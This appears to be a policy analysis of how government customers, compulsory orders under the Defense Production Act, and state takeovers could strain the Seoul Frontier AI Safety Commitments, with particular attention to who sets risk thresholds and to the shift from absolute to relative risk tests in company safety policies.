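# Conflicts between the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and a government chain of command

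## What the signatories promised, and what state control changes

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models promised to manage the severe risks those models could pose. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the text on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen developers signed at first, and four more joined in February 2025. Each signatory promised to decide in advance how much risk from a model is too much, to publish a document setting out that limit, and, in the extreme case, not to build or release the model. The promises are voluntary, and no government is a signatory.

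The commitments also assume that the developer is free to make these decisions itself. A government can limit that freedom by asking, as an important customer, for a model without certain restrictions, by issuing a legally binding demand, or by owning the developer and running it through officials who answer to a minister. The effect on each promise depends on its wording and on which power the government uses.

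### Origins and signatories

Much of the content of the Seoul commitments is older than the summit. The first company protocols for severe AI risks date from September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published outlines of their safety policies two months later for the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. The White House had obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) places the Seoul text in this line of voluntary instruments, along with a Canadian code of conduct for generative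 AI.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation, points out that the Commitments were modelled most closely on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The three companies had written those frameworks to govern their own decisions about training and release, and the Seoul text is also written from the point of view of a company making those decisions.

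The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer, is not among the twenty. In December 2024, it and sixteen other firms signed a separate Chinese pledge, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers strongly similar to the international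 efforts.

### The eight paragraphs

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official edition, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a full copy under the same title (2024). The official edition lists only one update, which added names in February 2025, so the May 2024 wording appears to be unchanged. Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, paragraph VI covers accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders.

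Under paragraph I, signatories assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle", always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how effective the mitigations are. Mitigations are measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Signatories should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate".

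Paragraph II introduces thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk counts as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A signatory sets out its thresholds, checks whether a model has crossed them and monitors how close it is to doing so. It should also explain how it arrived at them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under a note at the end of the text, a threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model operates. In every case, it should be possible to tell whether the threshold has been breached.

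Signatories promise in paragraph III to "articulate" how they will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. The two examples are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's consent.

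Paragraph IV makes two promises of quite different strength. Signatories first promise to set out the processes "they intend to follow" when a model's risks reach a threshold, including processes for going ahead only if the signatory judges that the residual risk (what remains after mitigation) would stay below the threshold. They also, "in the extreme", "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds.

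In paragraph V, signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards. In paragraph VI, they promise to "adhere" to the first five paragraphs and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources within the company to do so.

In paragraph VII, signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would "increase risk" or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. A government's secrecy order is not in itself an exception. If signatories cannot publish more detailed information, they should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments,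 academics and the public take part in assessing the models, the adequacy of the safety framework and the signatory's adherence to it. The safety framework is the public document in which a signatory sets out its thresholds, assessments and mitigations.

The promise to stop is the firmest in the document. It is the only one in the eight paragraphs that uses "commit" as a verb, and an outsider could in principle observe whether the company went ahead. But it depends on thresholds the company sets and on the company's own finding that no mitigation is sufficient. Most of the other paragraphs require a signatory to produce something, such as an assessment, a set of thresholds or an explanation, and leave much of the content to its judgment. Paragraph VIII is the loosest, because a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

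All the promises cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This excludes a narrow program that steers a drone, however dangerous it may be. The definition has no exemption for military or secret work, so it includes a general-purpose model near the frontier even when a government uses it for those purposes.

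The preamble also allows signatories' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve as the science does, provided that the signatory publishes an update with its reasons. On a narrow reading, a company may change only how it carries out the eight paragraphs. The parenthesis also allows a wider reading, in which the paragraphs are themselves approaches that can be revised and only the three general outcomes above them are fixed. On either reading, a signatory that changes course under government pressure owes the public an explanation, which that government may not want it to give.

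### The home government as adviser and recipient

The text defines the home government as the government of the country where the signatory has its headquarters, regardless of where its data centres are or the nationality of its customers. The United States is therefore the home government of eleven of the twenty signatories. Britain, which convened the first summit and co-hosted the second, is the home government of none, unless the London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from its American parent. A British ministry that buys a model from OpenAI is a foreign customer under this definition.

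Home governments appear in three of the commitments' eight paragraphs. In paragraph I, they are possible evaluators whose results a signatory should consider, and they may designate other evaluators. In paragraph II, they are among the trusted actors who give "input" on thresholds, and the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the home governments are party to. In paragraph VII, they receive the details that a signatory cannot publish. Paragraph VIII mentions governments in general as one kind of "external actor". In all of these roles, governments advise, test or receive reports. No provision covers a home government that orders a company to proceed, forbids it to publish or owns it.

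In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) reads paragraphs I and VII together to develop the most detailed version of the recipient role. He proposes that, before a large training run, a company disclose the expected dates, the amount of computing power, a description of the training data, the capabilities it expects and whether these will approach a threshold. It would also disclose the computing cluster's location and security, who will test the model, and how much time they will have. The public would get some of this information and the home government would get the rest. For instance, a company could state publicly that its cybersecurity is sufficient and give the government the exact level and the measures behind it.

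Belfield's reasons make sense for a government outside the company. Advance notice gives it time to prepare, and he says governments also want reassurance that nobody in their jurisdiction is conducting "unsafe, insecure, dangerous or secret frontier training runs". The reasoning weakens if the home government has itself commissioned a secret run. That government would then be both the "trusted actor" of paragraph VII and the source of the pressure. It would learn little from the notice that it did not already know, while the public and other governments, who would have the most use for a warning, may receive nothing.

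### Legal standing

The Commitments are promises by companies, which the preamble calls "voluntary commitments", and they create no duty for any state. In the leaders' declaration, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union "welcome" a statement of intent on safety science but only "note" the Commitments, a weaker form of support. China did not sign that declaration, and the United Arab Emirates joined only the ministers' statement the next day, so five of the Commitments' twenty signatories have a home government that did not sign the leaders' declaration.

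In the ministers' statement, governments accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. A model that a developer builds solely for a defence ministry is arguably neither. The ministers' examples of severe risk included a model's ability to help "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons and its ability to evade human oversight. The ministers also recalled that states have obligations under the weapons conventions, but their examples do not cover a government's own use of a model.

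*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that signatories do not have to justify their decisions to any body and that they revise their policies unilaterally. The paper rates voluntary laboratory commitments as failing on four of its six measures of governance. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Commitments in the official announcement and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

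Compliance has been mixed even where no government has interfered. The signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve that had published one. Six had published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight frameworks as missing, including those of all three Chinese signatories.

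Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found the promises in them so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them. It is therefore also hard to show that a government order made a company break its promises. Stelling and colleagues add that new legislation increasingly builds on the frameworks. Where it does, a framework may gain legal force that the Commitments themselves lack.

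Newer pledges have not changed this status. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, all of them Seoul signatories, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of these is a promise to stop, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In December 2026 several of the same companies agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development", LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

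A company that receives a lawful order therefore cannot argue that the Commitments forbid it to obey. It can point to its public promise and the embarrassment of breaking it, which may help somewhat in a negotiation but very little in court.

### Chain of command and classification

A chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass from a head of government or minister to the people who must carry them out. In the American armed forces, it runs from the president through the secretary of defense and senior commanders to the individual soldier, who commits an offence by disobeying a lawful order. Civil servants work under a milder version, in which the usual penalty for refusing an order is dismissal.

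Employees of a private company are outside the government's chain of command, so a general has no authority to order a developer's engineers to remove a safeguard. The government has to act through the company, using a contract the company has accepted or a law that binds it. A chief executive who invokes the stop promise is therefore making a business decision, whereas an official in the same position may be disobeying a superior.

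Classification is the official marking of information as secret. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much disclosure could damage national security. To see classified material, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a need to know, meaning their work requires that particular information. The government decides what to classify, so a company that accepts classified work can no longer decide alone who may read a test result or whether to mention one in public.

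### Three degrees of state control

The state has the least control when it is a customer. A government department buys access to a model or pays a developer to adapt one, and its influence comes from the contract's terms and the money at stake. The developer can refuse, but it then loses the business and perhaps the government's goodwill. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use suggests that these losses can be serious.

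A compulsory order is a legally binding demand on a privately owned company. The best-known American basis for such orders is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence. The company keeps its owners, managers and published safety framework, but it risks legal penalties if it refuses, and its remedy is to challenge the order in court.

In a takeover, the state becomes the developer's owner or direct manager. Officials then make the decisions that the Commitments assign to the signatory, and disagreements become internal ones between superiors and subordinates. One signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, has been in roughly this position from the start. It describes itself as part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. The government can hardly be the "external actor" of paragraph VIII for such an institute, although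 the institute belongs to the emirate and its home government is, strictly speaking, the UAE's federal government.

Real arrangements will often mix these forms. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes, and rarely with a seizure. By that broad definition, he thinks it has already begun, citing reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Trump told reporters in June 2026 that making the public a partner in the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

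A small stake without votes would not be a takeover, because the state could not use it to direct the company. It could still make it harder for the company to refuse the state's requests. Kalash worries mainly that a government with shares in a developer will regulate it gently, and he wants any such stake held by a separate public fund with capped or suspended voting rights. Both concerns are reasonable. For the Commitments, the size of the stake matters less than whether the state can use it to decide what the company trains, releases and publishes.

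| Paragraph | Promise | State power most likely to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Classification of models and test results, which limits who may evaluate them |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | A minister's or agency's authority to accept risks on the state's behalf |
| III | Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds | Contract terms that demand use without the developer's restrictions |
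| IV, processes | Set out what happens when risks reach a threshold | An official's permission to depart from a safety rule in a particular case |
| IV, stop promise | Do not develop or deploy if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | A compulsory order to continue development or supply |
| V | Keep investing in risk assessment and mitigation | An owner's control of budgets and priorities |
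| VI | Adhere to I–V and assign roles and resources | The duty of officials to obey orders after a takeover |
| VII | Be transparent in public and share further detail with trusted actors | Classification of the information that the signatory would publish |
| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | Clearance and need-to-know rules, which decide which outsiders may take part |

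## Who decides which risks are intolerable

The stop promise depends on the thresholds, so whoever sets them has a large say in when a developer must stop. Under paragraph II, the signatory sets them, with its home government as an adviser. A government that controlled the developer could set the thresholds itself. It could then avoid stopping without breaking the promise by raising a threshold until the model fell below it.

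### From adviser to decision-maker

The wording of paragraph II offers weak protection against this. In AGORA's copy of the text, signatories "set out" thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". "Set out" can mean publish as well as choose, and the sentence doesn't specify who deems the risks intolerable. On a literal reading, a developer would keep this part of the promise by publishing thresholds that a ministry had chosen.

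The requirement for "input from trusted actors" fits state control less well. Input is advice to a separate decision-maker, and a government cannot usefully advise itself. Home governments contribute "as appropriate", so a signatory can now decide when to consult its own. After a takeover, officials would make that decision and could also choose which other trusted actors to hear, if any. Paragraph II names no particular adviser apart from home governments.

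Signatories also measure their own models against the thresholds. An official who controls both the threshold and the measurement can make a model pass by raising the threshold or by accepting a lower estimate of the risk. Outsiders would see a higher threshold if the government published it, but they might never learn that the official had accepted a lower estimate. The Commitments require that somebody be able to detect a breach but don't specify who.

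The reasons behind a threshold would also be harder to publish. A company can usually cite test results and expert opinion, but a minister's real reasons may include intelligence about a rival or a military plan, which the government would want to keep secret. The examples of intolerable situations might change too. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). A government writing its own list would probably include foreign programmes and terrorists but leave out its own laboratories.

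The effect on a company's risk threshold depends on the power the government uses. A government customer cannot rewrite a published threshold, but it can ask for a different one for its own deployments, and the Commitments allow thresholds to depend on "deployment contexts". Vetted users on a closed network may well pose less risk than the general public, so a separate threshold is not necessarily an evasion. A compulsory order to continue does not change the threshold, so the company visibly exceeds it. In a takeover, officials can change the threshold and so avoid a visible breach.

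The Commitments would do little to stop a government from raising a risk threshold. They require a public explanation of the change but don't limit how high a threshold may go. Paragraphs IV and V refer to "pre-defined" thresholds, so a signatory that tested a model, found it over the limit and then raised the limit would go against the plain meaning of the text. A government that raised the limit a month before the test would have a better argument that the threshold was pre-defined.

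### Absolute and relative tests

A government could also keep the threshold but change the kind of test. Instead of requiring the model's residual risk to be below the limit (an absolute test), it could let the developer continue if total risk would be lower than if the developer stopped and a rival led (a relative test). The usual reasoning is that a careful leading developer can set standards that others copy and can keep a more reckless one from dominating the field.

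Let *m* be the risk from the developer's own model, *b* the rival's risk if the developer stops, and *c* the rival's risk if the developer continues. Under the relative test, continuing is better when *m* + *c* < *b*, that is, when the model's own risk is smaller than *b* − *c*, the amount by which continuing reduces the rival's risk.

In an invented example, the limit is a 0.01% chance of catastrophe a year, and the developer's model adds 0.05%. If the developer stops, the rival leads and its models pose a risk of 0.20%. At probabilities this small, the total is close to the sum of the two risks.

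| Invented case | Own model | Rival | Total | Absolute test | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 0% | 0.20% | 0.20% | – | – |
| Developer continues, large effect on rival | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | Stop | Continue |
| Developer continues, small effect on rival | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.21% | Stop | Stop |

The absolute test has the same result in both cases, because the model is five times over the limit whatever the rival does. The result of the relative test depends on whether continuing would bring the rival's risk below 0.15%. Nobody can measure that risk in advance, because it depends on how the rival, perhaps a foreign one, will respond to a decision the developer has not yet made. The developer also has to guess what the rival would do if the developer stopped.

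The relative test is also more convenient for a government that wants to proceed. Under the absolute test, the government would have to raise the limit from 0.01% to more than 0.05%, and anyone who read both versions of the safety framework could see the change. An official applying the relative test can leave the published limit alone and revise an estimate of the rival instead, and few people ever see that estimate.

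The rival may instead speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead induces others to race. If the rival in the invented example speeds up and its risk rises to 0.22%, the total becomes 0.27%, the worst outcome so far. Two developers who each think the other is more reckless can both apply the relative test, decide to continue, and be wrong about the effect on total risk.

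The Commitments appear to call for an absolute test. Paragraph II concerns the "severe risks posed by a model or system", and the promise to stop has no exception for a developer whose rivals are worse. However, a competitor's conduct could perhaps count among the "other relevant risk factors" on which thresholds may also rest, though that reading is strained. Anyone checking such a threshold would need to know about the rival's models as well as the signatory's.

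### Relative tests in company policies

Companies had started to move towards relative tests before any government took control of them. The clearest case is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level.

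Anthropic gave up its earlier aim of keeping absolute risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

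Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the latest edition, has an appendix on competitors that details two situations in which the company promises to delay development and deployment. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its safety measures match or exceed theirs. If a reckless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies, although the company says it would still strongly consider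 a pause.

Anthropic's version of the relative test is also looser than the inequality above. In what it calls "marginal risk analysis," the company argues that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. In the second invented case, the total rises from 0.20% to 0.21%. That increase fails a strict relative test, but a company could call it small and argue that the benefits outweigh it.

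The policy puts some checks on this kind of argument. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal analysis to proceed, it must describe how its models and mitigations compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation, and acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Where the marginal argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report. A government that adopted a relative test would have no comparable checks unless it created them.

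Critics consider the change a serious retreat. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original policy if it had intended one. The commenter seems right about the wording. Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses may still be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 too.

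OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted weaker conditions a year earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said that some mitigations are worth much less to society if only one company applies them, and that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on others doing the same. Both companies regularly revise these documents, so later editions may differ.

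Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves, three times in the five months after version 3.0. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that can replace the scarce experts a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold is arguably harder for a model to meet, although it also covers somewhat less extreme weapons, with consequences comparable to those of Covid-19 rather than far beyond them.

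The other two revisions, in April and July, concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 had set this at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. If computing power and better algorithms normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would give about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time. The July edition added that a steady or slowing pace does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

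Anthropic published a reason for each of these edits, and none looks like an evasion. But they show how much can depend on a definition that only specialists read, and an official who wanted to keep a project going could make a similar edit.

A more serious case followed on 10 November, when Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, Anthropic had said in its documentation for the new model Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's trajectory and the second a single model. Under the July policy, meeting the threshold does not in itself require a pause, and whether Anthropic must delay depends largely on how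 close it believes its competitors are.

### The state as judge

There is a good case for taking this decision away from companies, because severe risks fall on people who have no say in a developer's decisions, whereas an elected government has at least some mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept. Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy describes governance by third parties with power over all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

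Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and regulators able to block releases, internal use and even training where they consider the risks unacceptable.

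Governments may also be better at applying a relative test. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. An intelligence service may know more about a foreign laboratory's models, security and plans, and a regulator can require domestic companies to disclose theirs.

A government also faces different rivals than a company does. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. On those figures, a single company that paused for half a year might lose its position to several domestic competitors. A government able to hold back all American developers at once would face only foreign competitors, so it could accept a longer delay. Anthropic postponed its own next training run from November to January,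 a delay of at least six weeks.

A regulator can be fairly neutral between two domestic companies, but when the rival is another state, the government is judging a race in which it is competing. It may value military advantage for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He went on to argue for slowing down, but an official who wanted to speed up could use the same sentence. In the invented example, the claim amounts to a very high value for *b*, the rival's risk if we stop.

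Governments have misjudged rivals before. In the late 1950s, some American officials estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have a large lead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had revealed only a handful of Soviet ones. Politicians outside the government had warned of a "missile gap" but could not check whether it existed, because the evidence against it was secret. An overestimate of a foreign AI laboratory could last as long, and each upward revision would make it easier to continue developing a model.

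Outsiders already struggle to check such judgments when a private company makes them. In November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's progress, based on internal data and interviews, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A government could also withhold details because they might help others go faster, and could impose legal penalties on anyone who disclosed them.

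The strongest arguments for state limits therefore support a regulator with some independence from the ministries that buy or commission models. Such a body could use the state's information and set binding limits for every domestic developer without having to win the AI race itself. The Commitments do not provide for that separation, since "home government" covers the regulator, the intelligence service and the defence ministry.

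Legislation can also give a government a power it can seldom use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. Under a law like that, the federal government would have formal authority over which risks are intolerable, but in most cases the company would decide using its own threshold.

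### What the governments agreed at Seoul

Thresholds shared by many governments would be harder for any one of them to move. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included the United States, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Three signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are based in China. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements.

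Ministers at the Seoul summit said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This wording does not oblige a government to adopt a threshold or to apply one to its own projects. Official and press accounts made the result sound firmer. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* used the phrase "red lines" in its headline.

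The planned thresholds would also have differed from those in paragraph II, because ministers wanted to identify the point at which a risk would be severe without mitigation, while the companies promised to define the point at which it becomes intolerable. Two governments could agree that a model has dangerous biological capabilities and still disagree about how much of that danger to accept. An international panel could help to answer the largely technical question of what a model can do, but how much danger to accept is a political question, which the ministers left open.

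The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. So although Paragraph II requires thresholds to align with "relevant international agreements", there is no agreed AI limit for them to align with. The agreements that can help set thresholds are older ones about weapons.

### Limits in treaty law

The ministers named three of these: the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540. The simplest example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its parties under any circumstances to develop or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or to help anyone else make or acquire biological weapons. Parties must also prohibit and prevent such work on their territory. The Chemical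 Weapons Convention has a similar ban, and Resolution 1540 forbids states to support non-state actors who seek weapons of mass destruction.

All six home governments of the Seoul signatories are parties to both conventions. If one of them took over a developer and decided that a 5% chance of some harm was tolerable, that decision would not change what the conventions prohibit. International law does not accept domestic rules as a justification for breaking a treaty. In the United States, a federal statute also makes it a crime to knowingly develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, and an official cannot override it by editing a safety framework.

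The relative test also fails under the Biological Weapons Convention. The ban applies "in any circumstances", so a party may not develop a biological weapon even if a rival is developing a worse one. It can withdraw, but this is slower and far more public than changing a number in a company document, because the party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state which extraordinary events led to its decision.

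However, the limit covers much less than paragraph II does. The treaty prohibits certain activities and purposes but sets no numerical limits like those in some nuclear programmes. A state may study dangerous pathogens for vaccines or other protective work, and it could argue that a model with the same knowledge serves the same purpose. It is harder to say whether releasing a model that makes a terrorist attack somewhat more likely would breach the duty to prevent. That would probably depend on what the government knew and which precautions it took.

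Enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention is also weak. The treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. No comparable treaty covers models that escape human control or automate AI research, and a government in charge of a developer could change the thresholds for those risks on its own.

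## The promise to stop, and a government order to continue

A threshold has little effect unless the signatory acts when a model reaches it. Paragraph IV describes what the signatory should do, and its last sentence is the promise to stop. A government order to continue would directly contradict that promise. In the United States, the government's power to give such an order rests mainly on the Defense Production Act. The relevant parts of the Act expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them, and their reach depends on what the government demands.

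### Paragraph IV as a procedure

Read with the three paragraphs before it, paragraph IV describes a loop. The signatory assesses the model and compares the result with its threshold. If the risk meets or exceeds the threshold, the signatory applies mitigations and assesses the model again. It continues development or deployment only if, in AGORA's copy of the text, "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Otherwise it can try further mitigations and repeat the assessment. If no mitigation will bring the risk below the threshold, the signatory must not develop or deploy the model.

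The processes and the promise to stop treat uncertainty differently. Under the processes, a signatory may continue only if it finds that the residual risk would stay below the threshold, so a company that doesn't know should wait. The promise to stop applies only if mitigations "cannot be applied", and a company that hopes for a better safeguard next month may never reach that conclusion. Most real cases will probably involve a developer that is unsure about its safeguards, and such a developer is covered only by the processes, which it only "intend[s] to follow".

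The words "in the extreme" are somewhat ambiguous. In its announcement, the UK government paraphrased them as "in the most extreme circumstances". An official could read that as an additional condition and argue that a model was over the threshold but the situation was not extreme. The original phrase more naturally means that the condition will rarely arise, because the rest of the sentence states the condition itself.

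The promise also covers development, so training a model further would break it even if nobody outside the laboratory ever used the result. However, the text does not require a signatory to delete an existing model, so a company that stops may still have a model that a government wants.

In the original text, "they" are the signatories throughout. State control can change who makes each decision.

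| Step | State as customer | Compulsory order | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Company, perhaps alongside the customer's own tests | Company, perhaps to the government's deadline | Officials or staff who report to them |
| Compare the result with the threshold | Company | Company | Officials, who can also change the threshold |
| Apply mitigations | Company, within the terms of its contract | Company, unless the order rules some out | Officials, who control the budget and schedule |
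| Assess the residual risk | Company | Company | Officials |
| Continue or stop | Company | Government, subject to the courts | Officials |

Under a compulsory order, the company assesses the risk but the government decides whether to continue. The company may conclude that the residual risk is too high and still have to continue, which paragraph IV does not provide for. If the government takes over the company, officials control both the assessment and the decision, so they could follow every step of the procedure and still reach the result they wanted.

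### American powers to compel a company

The main compulsory powers of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, are in section 4511(a) of title 50 of the US Code. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is the fullest analysis of how they would apply to an AI developer. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote it after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

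Agencies most often use the power to set priorities, which lets the president require a company to perform a government contract before its other work. They regularly use it in defence procurement, including for software. An AI developer under such an order would have to process the government's requests before those of its other customers.

The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that governments had barely used it since. Courts have therefore had few chances to define its limits.

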